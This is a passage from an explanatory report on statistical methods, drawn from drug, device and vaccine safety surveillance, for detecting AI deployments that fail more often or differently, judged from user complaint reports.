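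Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using data from a 2020 tropical storm, since they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. The correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88 across groups of similar incidents but only 0.20 for single incidents. The method is therefore better at comparing neighborhoods than at estimating when a single tree fell.

The method assumes that different people encounter the same lasting problem and report it independently. A draft note doesn't meet this assumption because normally only one doctor sees it. An outdated drug list that affects every doctor at North is more like a fallen tree, provided that someone can tell which reports concern it. Even then, doctors who hear that a colleague has already complained may not report the problem themselves, which would make the estimated rate too low.

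*Capture–recapture* estimates a total from two separate lists of the same kind of problem. Suppose North's doctors report 60 wrong doses, its pharmacists report 50, and 15 are on both lists. The doctors reported 15 of the pharmacists' 50, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all wrong doses, there were 200 in total.

This works only if being on one list does not change a problem's chance of being on the other, and if analysts can match entries correctly. Both groups may notice only the most obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. But if a doctor corrects a dose before the pharmacist sees it, the overlap is too small and the total too large. The overlap was also too small for complaints about power steering in the Saturn Ion, probably because owners who had complained to one organization saw little reason to complain to the other. Only five complaints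 were on both NHTSA's list and GM's, so the same formula would imply about 850,000 failures, far more than GM's roughly 30,000 warranty claims.

More elaborate models reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) sorts incidents into classes and assumes that sources report independently within each class. It accounts for sources being more likely to report severe incidents, but acknowledges that some dependence between sources may remain.

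When a second list isn't available, outside statistics can be used instead. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) uses national crime figures to judge whether a college with few reports has few assaults or a low reporting rate. The result for each college depends partly on how well the national figures fit that college. AI deployments have no established equivalent of national crime figures.

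In a *sample audit*, someone checks a random selection of cases, whether or not anyone complained, and compares the results with the reports. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) used New York's scheduled inspections for this purpose in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*. They excluded inspections that followed a complaint, because those would find more problems wherever people complained more. Among places in similar condition, higher-income neighborhoods reported more problems.

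A survey can be a cheaper alternative to an audit. During the 2007 floor mat investigation, NHTSA wrote to more than 1,800 Lexus owners. About 600 replied, and 10% of them had experienced unintended acceleration. Owners who had experienced it may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the others contacted had, the overall rate would have been about 3%.

For the note-takers, reviewers could compare 1,000 randomly chosen drafts from each hospital with recordings of the consultations. Suppose they find ten wrong doses at each, which suggests about 200 among each hospital's 20,000 notes. If North's doctors sent 60 reports and South's sent 10, their reporting rates are about 30% and 5%. Because these estimates are based on only ten wrong doses per hospital, North's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 63%, and South's from 3% to 10%. But the ranges don't overlap, which is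 good evidence that reporting habits differ.

The audit depends on a random sample and on reviewers who recognize the errors. It also takes far more work than reading complaints, but the hospitals would not need to repeat it every month. They could use the estimated reporting rates to interpret later reports until a new form, a training course or a news story changed how readily doctors complain.

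## How can a signal be found when nobody knows how often each system is used?

Analysts can compare what people complain about instead of how often they complain. If 15% of one hospital's complaints about a note-taker concern wrong medication, compared with about 3% at all other hospitals, that deployment deserves a closer look, even if nobody knows how many notes its doctors write. Drug regulators use this comparison, known as *disproportionality analysis*, because they receive huge numbers of reports on suspected side effects and rarely know how many people took each drug. The comparison can show that one deployment has an unusual mix of problems, but not that it is worse than the others.

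### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company has 2,000 reports about its note-taker. One hospital's deployment, A, accounts for 200 of them, including 30 about wrong medication. All other deployments account for the remaining 1,800, including 60 about wrong medication.

| | Wrong medication | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment A | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other deployments | c = 60 | d = 1,740 | 1,800 |
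| Total | 90 | 1,910 | 2,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the standard measures. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of A's reports that concern wrong medication, divided by the same share for all other deployments:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (30/200) ÷ (60/1,800) = 4.5

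The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares wrong-medication reports with reports of other problems, rather than with the total:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30/170) ÷ (60/1,740) ≈ 5.1

Analysts can also work out how many wrong-medication reports A would have if its mix matched that of the whole database. Wrong medication accounts for 90 of the 2,000 reports, so the expected number among A's 200 is 9:

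observed / expected = 30/9 ≈ 3.3

This ratio is lower than the PRR because the 90 include A's own 30 reports, which raise the expected number.

A common rule treats a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from an equal mix, is at least 4. A's chi-square is about 54. An ROR usually counts as a signal if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1, and A's interval runs from 3.2 to 8.2.

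The number of notes does not appear in any of these formulas because it cancels out. Each count of reports is exposure × problem rate × reporting rate, so for deployment A:

a / b = (exposure × medication error rate × reporting rate) / (exposure × rate of other problems × reporting rate)

If A's doctors report the same share of both kinds of problem, the reporting rate cancels and only the two problem rates remain. It then doesn't matter that they write more notes than doctors elsewhere or complain three times as readily. But the reporting rate won't cancel if A's pharmacists have just asked doctors to report wrong doses, because a will rise and b will not. Publicity about one kind of fault can have the same effect.

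### Small counts

Ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of some problem at a small clinic and receive one, the ratio is 100, although the report could be a slip of the keyboard. The *information component* (IC) reduces this effect by adding half a report to both numbers. pvda's *Information component*, a page of documentation for a statistics package, gives the formula:

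IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports is as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many. Adding the half is a form of *shrinkage*, which pulls extreme results toward the expected value. It reduces the clinic's ratio from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. A's ratio barely changes, from 3.3 to 30.5/9.5, or 3.2, which gives an IC of 1.7.

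The usual test is whether the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives an approximation for that lower end:

IC − 3.3 / √(observed + 0.5) − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5

For A, the result is about 1.1, so even on a cautious reading A has twice the expected number of wrong-medication reports. One or two reports can never pass this test, however unexpected they are. The pvda documentation gives a minimum of four reports, but its formula can also flag three if the expected number is below about 0.34.

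The statistician William DuMouchel proposed a more flexible kind of shrinkage in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). An analyst calculates the expected number of reports for every combination of product and problem, in a table with millions of cells, most of which contain 0 or 1 reports. The analyst then estimates how widely the ratios of observed to expected reports vary across the whole table, and uses that estimate to decide how far to shrink each ratio. This is called an *empirical Bayes* method because the data determine the amount of shrinkage. If most products have roughly the expected mix of problems, a huge ratio based on one report is probably due to chance and shrinks almost to 1, while a high ratio based on 50 reports hardly changes.

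The FDA's white paper *Data Mining at FDA* illustrates the effect with a single report that has a ratio of 10,000 but gets a score close to 1. Combinations with four or more reports can produce clear signals much more easily. By 2014, the agency was using the method routinely on drug reports, but its data mining of device reports was still in development.

### How other complaints hide a signal

Suppose A's servers slow down and its doctors send 400 complaints about the delays. The note-taker makes the same medication errors as before, and doctors still send 30 reports about them.

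| Measure | Before | After | Needed for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wrong-medication reports | 30 of 200 | 30 of 600 | At least 3 |
| PRR | 4.5 | 1.5 | At least 2 |
| ROR, with 95% interval | 5.1 (3.2 to 8.2) | 1.5 (0.97 to 2.4) | Lower end above 1 |
| Observed / expected | 30/9 | 30/22.5 | – |
| IC, with lower end of interval | 1.7 (1.1) | 0.4 (−0.2) | Lower end above 0 |

The signal has disappeared on every measure. A's medication problem hasn't changed, but it now makes up 5% of A's complaints instead of 15%. If analysts leave complaints about slowness out of both rows of the table, the PRR returns to 4.5 (assuming the other deployments had none).

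Reports from another deployment can also hide A's signal. Suppose a new hospital joins the database with 400 reports, 300 of them about wrong medication. The share of reports about wrong medication across all other deployments rises from 3.3% to 16.4%, and A's PRR falls to 0.9. Drug-safety researchers call this *masking*. To check for it, they repeat the analysis without the product or problem that dominates the reports.

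*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes such a check. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports on the drugs under study. When the researchers compared each of the other drugs with methylphenidate alone, signals for those drugs increased 4.8-fold. They add that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

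Databases of AI reports may be more vulnerable because they are smaller and a few products dominate them. Two products accounted for most of the device reports that Babic and colleagues studied, so comparing a radiology program with "all other AI devices" in that set would mostly mean comparing it with those two.

### What the ratio does not measure

A PRR of 4.5 does not mean that A makes medication errors 4.5 times as often as the other deployments. The same table is compatible with very different error rates, depending on how many notes each side wrote:

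| Notes at A | Notes elsewhere | Wrong-medication reports per 1,000 notes at A | Same, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 60,000 | 15 | 1 |

In the first row, A has no medication problem compared with the others. Medication makes up a large share of its complaints because it has few complaints about anything else, 17 per 1,000 notes against 87 elsewhere, so A is the better deployment. In the second row, doctors at A report wrong medication 15 times as often. An analyst who knew the numbers of notes could tell these cases apart, and Dai and colleagues designed tests for analysts who know each deployment's share of use.

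The method also fails when a deployment makes every kind of error more often by the same factor. Suppose hospital B's microphones are so poor that its note-taker makes five times as many errors of every kind. B's doctors send five times as many reports on medication, omissions, names and formatting, so the mix of reports doesn't change and every PRR stays at 1. This gap is serious because several causes of inconsistent behavior, such as an older model or a lower-precision copy of the weights, could plausibly make many kinds of output worse together.

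A fault that all deployments share is invisible for a similar reason. If an update triples wrong doses at every hospital, medication takes up a larger share of complaints everywhere and no hospital stands out. Analysts would need to compare the reports with earlier ones from before the update or with reports about a competing product. The FDA's white paper describes *change-point analysis*, a method for finding the date when the average or variability of a series of counts shifted. This method could reveal the faulty update but not differences between hospitals.

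Finally, A may have different patients. A heart clinic's consultations involve more drugs than a skin clinic's, so more of its complaints will concern medication even if the software works equally well at both. Analysts can reduce this problem by *stratifying*, which here means comparing clinics only with others of the same type and then combining the results. They can do this only if the reports include the type of clinic.

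For reasons like these, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of two drugs. This would require evidence that people report problems with both drugs equally readily. They add that studies have found only weak to moderate correlations between disproportionality measures and actual relative risks.

The FDA nevertheless found such a comparison useful for two drugs, propylthiouracil and methimazole. Doctors had used them interchangeably for more than 60 years to treat children with Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. Reports on propylthiouracil contained strong signals for several kinds of severe liver injury in patients aged 17 or younger, while those on methimazole did not. Propylthiouracil was already known to damage the liver, but it was a surprise that methimazole appeared to be safer. Doctors now largely restrict propylthiouracil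 to women in the first three months of pregnancy.

Similarly, a company looking for inconsistent deployments wants to know whether supposedly interchangeable systems fail in different ways. It could reasonably use disproportionality to choose which deployments to examine, but it should not rank hospitals by PRR, because hospital B would look normal.

### Duplicates, categories and many comparisons

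The calculation counts each report as a separate problem. Suppose 20 of A's 30 wrong-medication reports are copies of the others, because a doctor resubmitted a form or the hospital and the software company both filed the same complaint. Without the copies, A has 10 wrong-medication reports among 180, and its PRR falls from 4.5 to 1.7. Duplicates elsewhere in the database can hide a signal by raising the expected count. Cutroneo and colleagues write that there is no agreed best way to find duplicates and that some usually remain after cleaning, so they recommend reading the reports behind a signal.

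Whoever sorts the reports into categories can change the result just as much. Suppose A's staff file every wrong dose under "medication", while staff at other hospitals file 120 of theirs under "treatment plan". If an analyst moves those 120 reports to "medication", the share at other hospitals rises from 60 to 180 of 1,800, and A's PRR falls to 1.5. Inconsistent filing, which also affected GM's early warning reports, caused most of the apparent difference.

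If analysts use very narrow categories, such as one for each drug, A's 30 reports might become 15 pairs, each too small to count as a signal. Very broad categories, such as "wrong content", could hide the medication errors among misspelled names. Analysts can also be tempted to try several groupings and keep the one that produces a signal, so they should choose the categories before they look at the results.

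Medical device reports are already categorized inconsistently. *Challenges Associated with the Safety Signal Detection Process for Medical Devices* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2021) found that regulators used several coding systems, and that there was no way to translate between some of them. In one international system, many events were filed under "no code available".

A language model can apply one set of categories to every report, but its errors affect the comparison. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify public reports of AI incidents. According to its developers, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they describe the trends as indicative and in need of further analysis. For a comparison between hospitals, overall agreement matters less than whether the model makes the same errors everywhere.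 If hospital A's doctors write "wrong dose" and doctors elsewhere write "plan incorrect", the model could misclassify the second group's reports more often.

As with NHTSA's statistical tests, making many comparisons produces false alarms. With 50 hospitals and 20 categories, about 25 of the 1,000 ratios would have a 95% interval entirely above 1 even if no hospital differed from the rest and every category had plenty of reports. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with this problem. Shrinkage removes many false signals that come from small counts. The 25 flagged combinations can also be tested again on next month's reports, when on average fewer than one would pass by chance. Retesting would not remove a false signal caused by a lasting difference in reporting habits, which would recur every month.

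### How often it is right about known harms

To measure accuracy, researchers need a list of harms whose causes they already know. Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, used 165 pairs of a drug and a harm in which the drug is known to cause the harm, and 234 in which it is believed not to. The harms were heart attacks, acute liver injury, acute kidney injury and bleeding in the digestive tract. They searched for signals in the World Health Organization's database of more than 21 million reports.

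Their main analysis, which used the ROR, missed 59 of the 165 real harms and wrongly flagged 17 of the 234 false pairs. The results changed considerably when they included different reports or compared each drug with a different group:

| Analysis using the ROR | Real harms missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that name the drug as a suspect | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| Only reports from doctors and pharmacists | 43.0% | 5.9% |
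| Only similar drugs as the comparison | 52.1% | 16.6% |
| Only the first five years after approval | 60% | 3.4% |
| Also reports in which the patient merely took the drug | 24.2% | 37.6% |

Real harms were unusually common in this test. Where they are rarer, even a false alarm rate of 7.3% can mean that most signals are false. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 combinations, of which 100 involve real harms. At the rates in the main analysis, they would find about 64 of the real ones and raise about 720 false alarms, so only about one signal in 12 would be real. Screening may still be worthwhile if the alternative is to investigate all 10,000, but each signal would need a careful check before anyone acted on it.

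The comparison with similar drugs is the most relevant here, and it did worse than the main analysis on both counts. Cutroneo and colleagues explain one way this can happen. If a cancer drug damages the heart, the signal may vanish when analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. An analyst who compares deployments of one AI product faces the same risk, because the deployments may share faults. But missing a shared fault is less of a problem when looking for inconsistency, because the aim is to find faults that only some deployments have.

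For about 60% of the drug–harm pairs, at least one of the seven analyses gave a signal and at least one did not, so an analyst could often get either answer by choosing the analysis. Agreement between analyses still helped distinguish real harms from false pairs. Half of the real harms produced signals in five or more analyses, while at least half of the false pairs produced none. Khouri and colleagues recommend choosing the analyses in advance and publishing all of them.

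Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 versions of five methods on 220 products in seven databases of drug reports. The threshold for a signal affected the results far more than the choice of formula did, and no method was best everywhere. Accuracy also varied between databases, so a company cannot assume that these results would hold for its own reports about AI systems.

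There is less evidence from medical devices. The FDA's white paper describes a later analysis of MAUDE reports on Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some leads broke and caused unnecessary shocks. Data mining could have produced a signal in March 2006, 10 months before traditional methods revealed the problem. But the analysts already knew which device was faulty, and the white paper does not report how many devices without faults the same method would have flagged.

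Device reports have also led to at least one false alarm. *Questions and Methods in Surveillance Programs* (Lagakos and DuMouchel, 2006) describes how the FDA warned in 2003, based on reports, that a drug-coated stent (a tube that keeps an artery open) might cause more blood clots than bare metal ones. A year later, the FDA also had reports on bare metal stents and data from a registry that followed patients with the drug-coated one. It concluded that the clot rate was no higher.

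Cutroneo and colleagues consider disproportionality most useful for rare, distinctive harms that a drug is likely to have caused, and least useful for common illnesses with many causes. By that standard, it would work better for reports of stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers than for complaints that Claude had become less intelligent.

### What researchers have tried with AI reports

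No published study appears to have used disproportionality analysis to compare deployments of one AI system. Even for medical devices, there are few examples. Pane and colleagues found only two articles that applied it to databases of device reports, and *Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports* (2020) recommends the approach but notes that researchers have published few uses of signal detection.

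Work on AI reports has mostly addressed other questions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and cites studies that reconstruct the causes of single events. Other researchers look for trends across many systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from epidemiology and treats the number of incidents as an imperfect indicator of which phase a type of AI harm has reached. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversational AI and self-harm, and concludes that public data can support meaningful analysis despite their gaps.

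Public incident data would be hard to put into a two-by-two table of deployments. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that the AI Incident Database combines technologies as different as chatbots and self-driving cars without a comprehensive structure, which makes patterns difficult to see. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that uncertainty about causes, severity and the technical details of the systems is unavoidable. An analyst cannot assign an incident to a row without knowing which deployment it involved.

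Because OpenAI's feedback command for Codex links each report to its hardware, engineers could have compared the mix of complaints from each cluster of servers. But OpenAI also knows how many sessions each cluster handles, so it could calculate complaints per session instead. Disproportionality analysis would be more useful to a regulator or a group of hospitals that had reports labeled by deployment but no usage figures.

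## What can be tested when each deployment's share of use is known?

A company that knows how much people use each deployment can test whether one of them produces a larger share of complaints than its share of use. If the company can also bound how much reporting habits differ between deployments, it can calculate a minimum for how much more often that deployment fails. This test could catch a hospital like B, where poor microphones make every kind of error five times as common. B's share of complaints would be well above its share of use, but disproportionality analysis misses B because its mix of complaints is normal.

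Dai and colleagues developed the test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. A group can be defined by anything that the reports record. Their example is patients who received the same batch of a drug, which may have been badly made. The users of one AI deployment or configuration can also be a group, although the paper's experiments were on vaccines and mortgages.

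### From a share of reports to a minimum risk

Suppose deployment A handles 10% of a product's sessions. If all deployments were equally reliable and all users equally ready to complain, A would produce about 10% of the reports. The operator picks a factor, β, and tests whether A's share of reports is more than β times its share of use. With β = 1.5, the operator tests whether A's share of reports is above 15%.

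A's excess can come from more problems or from more reports per problem. Since reports are the product of exposure, problem rate and reporting rate, dividing A's reports per session by the average for all deployments gives

share of reports / share of use = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is A's problem rate divided by the average problem rate. *Relative reporting* is A's number of reports per actual problem, divided by the average number. Complaints about correct output count as reports here, so they also raise A's relative reporting.

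If the left side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group overreports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), and the test finds a group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population. That group's risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

For an invented AI example, suppose a configuration with 10% of sessions produces 20% of reports in the long run, so β = 2:

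| Most that its users could overreport (b) | Minimum relative risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (no overreporting) | 2 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 |

With b = 2, nothing follows about the configuration, because its users may simply report twice as readily as average.

The operator has to estimate b from a source other than the reports, such as the sample audit described earlier. In that example, North's doctors reported 30% of wrong doses and South's reported 5%. If those were the only two hospitals and they had equal numbers of notes and errors, North's relative reporting would be 30/17.5, or about 1.7. North's reports would then count as evidence against its note-taker only if they made up more than 86% of all reports.

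The test compares A with an average that includes A itself, which makes large deployments look closer to normal. If a deployment has 60% of sessions, its share of reports can be at most 1.67 times its share of use, even if every report comes from it. An operator with one very large deployment should therefore choose a low β. The effect is slight for a small deployment. If A has 10% of sessions and 1.6 times the average risk, it has about 1.7 times the risk of the other deployments.

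Dai and colleagues also derive a minimum for the problem rate, but it requires knowing how often users report wrong and correct outputs, relative to the overall report rate. Suppose users send one report per 1,000 notes across all deployments. A's doctors report 10% of wrong notes, 100 times the overall rate, and one in 2,000 correct notes, half the overall rate. If A's share of reports is at least twice its share of use, its problem rate is at least (2 − 0.5)/(100 − 0.5), or about 1.5%.

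### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an operator would like to check for a problem after each one. An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable because every check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), a standard test designed to have a 10% false alarm rate quickly exceeded that rate when it was repeated as data arrived.

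One of Dai and colleagues' two solutions treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the operator wants to know whether A's share of reports is above 12.5%, which is 1.25 times its 10% share of use. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each report coming from A. After each report,

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − βs)]

Here x is 1 if the report came from A and 0 otherwise, s is A's share of use, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. With s = 0.125 and λ = 0.5, a report from A multiplies the stake by 1.4375 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9375. If exactly 12.5% of reports come from A, the multipliers average 1 and the game is fair. If fewer come from A, the operator loses money on average.

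A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The operator can therefore check the stake after every report and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If A's true share of reports is 20%, the stake grows by about 2.1% per report and reaches $20 after roughly 143 reports. Dai and colleagues' method adjusts λ for each bet using the earlier reports, so the bets get larger once A seems to be sending too many.

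An operator with 50 deployments runs 50 such games at once. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the operator allows each game a 0.1% chance, one-fiftieth of the total. This standard adjustment is called the *Bonferroni correction*. Each stake must then reach $1,000 instead of $20. Because the stake grows exponentially, this takes about 330 reports instead of 143, or 2.3 times as many reports for 50 times as many deployments.

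The other solution counts A's reports and raises an alarm when the count is too far above the limit. After t reports on m deployments, with a permitted false alarm probability of α, the count must reach

t × βs + C × √(2.07 × t × ln[m × (2 + log₂ t)² / α])

The first part is the number of reports A could send without exceeding the limit, and the second is a margin for chance and repeated checking. With C = ½, the guarantee holds for any number of reports. If A is the only deployment tested, the limit after 1,000 reports is 125, and A needs 190 reports to trigger an alarm. Dai and colleagues also try a smaller C based on how much the count is expected to vary, which lowers the requirement to 168. This version can raise an alarm sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports, so they require a minimum number of reports before it can do so.

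### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

Dai and colleagues first tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government figures, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. All three versions of the test flagged young men first. The table gives the total number of myocarditis reports received before each alarm, with a permitted false alarm probability of 10%.

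| Group | β | Counting, approximate guarantee | Counting, strict guarantee | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29 | 2 | 34 (February 22) | 69 (March 28) | 61 (March 23) |
| Men aged 18–29 | 3 | 70 (March 30) | 111 (April 20) | 80 (April 5) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 2 | 256 (May 10) | 530 (May 30) | 241 (May 8) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 3 | 324 (May 18) | 612 (June 6) | 302 (May 15) |

The alarms for boys came later partly because the vaccine was not authorized for ages 12 to 15 until May. In 100 random reorderings of the reports, the betting test found an affected group within 100 reports about 80 times, and the strict counting test did so about 20 times.

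These figures don't include the work of deciding what to look for. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, individual case reports from Israel and the United States first revealed the problem in young men. Dai and colleagues already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. Their test also compares vaccinated people only with each other, so it would flag young men if they were more prone to myocarditis regardless of vaccination. An AI deployment that handles harder cases could trigger an alarm for the same reason.

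The mortgage experiment was a harder test because some of the reports were mistaken. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They had no real complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. In the most helpful pattern, those with healthy finances reported 90% of the time and those in the worst financial position reported 10% of the time. The least helpful pattern reversed these rates. In the intermediate pattern, every refused applicant reported.

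The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, followed by the actual relative risk of the group it flagged:

| β | Healthy applicants report most | All refused applicants report | Healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
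| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups had a high risk even when most reports were misleading, but the β/b bound did not guarantee this. In the least helpful pattern, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harmful refusal, so even β = 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. The test probably succeeded because groups that lenders often refused were also often refused when their finances were healthy. An operator can't count on a similar coincidence in complaints about AI.

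Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test take 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher values if it stops quickly. Rerunning the test this way does not invalidate its guarantee.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that one report doesn't make the next more likely to come from the same deployment. A doctor who files many reports, like the sleep specialist in San Francisco, breaks this assumption. In the betting example with λ = 0.5, nine reports in a row from one doctor at A would turn $1 into $26 and raise an alarm. The operator could count each doctor at most once a month and compare the result with A's share of doctors instead of its share of notes. This discards some information but prevents one doctor from causing an alarm alone.

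Tests of this kind can fail badly on real data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied a related method to data from forecasting systems, and the method raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The study recommends checking how often a test raises alarms on data with no known problem. For AI reports, an operator could run the test on past reports from months when all deployments are known to have worked equally well.

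Shares of use can also change, especially during a gradual release. Suppose a new version handles 10% of sessions on Monday and 40% on Friday, and works as well as the old one. On Friday it will produce about 40% of reports. An operator who still uses Monday's figure will think it is producing four times its share of reports. The betting test can avoid this mistake by using the current share for each bet. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops similar tests for changing models and populations. But if a doctor reports Monday's error on Friday, the operator needs Monday's share, so the report must include the date of the error.

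A rise in reporting that affects every deployment equally is less of a problem. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) studied a similar test for software releases in which a company randomly assigns users to an old or new version. They show that the chance of the next error coming from the new version depends on its share of users and its relative error rate, so busy hours and other surges common to both versions cancel out. Random assignment should also make the two groups' tasks and reporting habits similar. An AI company that releases an update this way could reasonably assume that b is close to 1, unless users know which version they have or the new version's errors are easier to notice.

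A fault is harder to detect if it starts after the test has been running for a long time. Suppose A behaves normally for 500 reports before it develops a fault. With λ fixed at 0.5, the operator's dollar will have shrunk to about two-thousandths of a cent by then, and it would take about 660 more reports to reach $20, rather than 143. Adjusting the bets reduces this loss, because the operator bets little while A looks normal. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to *e-detectors*, methods designed to find a change partway through a series. They control how often false alarms occur on average, instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

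Finally, the reports may not record the grouping that matters. If a faulty type of server handles 5% of sessions at each of 20 hospitals, every hospital will have the same increase in problems and none will stand out. The test could find the fault only if each report identified the server type. Dai and colleagues address this by testing every combination of the recorded features. The extra tests require a larger Bonferroni correction, but this makes faults only slightly harder to detect. However, each combination is smaller than the groups it comes from, and the operator needs to know its share of use. For the vaccine experiment, they had to estimate these shares by multiplying each age group's share by each sex's share. For AI, such estimates could be far off. If North has 20% of sessions and older hardware handles 30%, multiplying gives 6% for North's sessions on older hardware, but the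 true share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

### How vaccine monitoring avoids the reporting problem

Vaccine safety researchers have used sequential tests for about two decades, usually on medical records instead of voluntary reports. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organizations. Every week, each organization counts how many members have received a vaccine and how many of them were later diagnosed with certain conditions. The organizations record a seizure whether or not anyone blames the vaccine, so researchers don't have to guess b.

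One of the project's successes came from comparing two products meant to do the same job. Some children received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox instead of two separate injections. Slides from Kaiser Permanente, one of the organizations involved, show that weekly testing raised a signal for seizures after 43,353 doses, and a follow-up analysis confirmed it. Children who received the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of seizures, and the CDC changed its advice to favor separate injections for the first dose.

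The project's original test required researchers to choose in advance how large an increase to look for. For one vaccine, it gave opposite answers depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. Davis explains that this can happen when the true increase is 20%, because the data then fit a 20% increase better than no increase, but fit no increase better than a doubling. The project switched to a test called *MaxSPRT*, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. Dai and colleagues' test avoids the problem by treating β as a minimum, so a deployment with three times its share of reports will eventually be flagged whether β is 1.2 or 2.

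MaxSPRT requires more planning than the betting test. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, researchers must decide in advance how many times they will check the data and how much data to expect at each check. The betting test can continue indefinitely, which suits an AI product whose future use is hard to predict.

Medical records do not remove every source of error. In an early trial of the Datalink's system, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led researchers to expect the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, which made the newer vaccine look worse. The result reversed once researchers corrected for this trend. A company that compares this month's AI complaints with last year's could make the same mistake if it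 has since added a feedback button. Comparing deployments over the same period avoids this if they all got the button at the same time.

The first people to receive a product may also be unusual. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies that used this kind of monitoring, describes an early signal that the shingles vaccine Shingrix increased the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, fivefold. The increase did not last as monitoring continued. The review notes that early recipients tend to be at higher risk. Similarly, the first hospitals to install an AI update may be large centers with difficult cases.

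Researchers can check for such errors with a *negative control*, an outcome that the product should not affect. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed monthly tests on records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The tests raised signals for myocarditis and for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, before the Korean regulator acted on either. The tests raised none for the negative control, colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that vaccines are not thought to cause.

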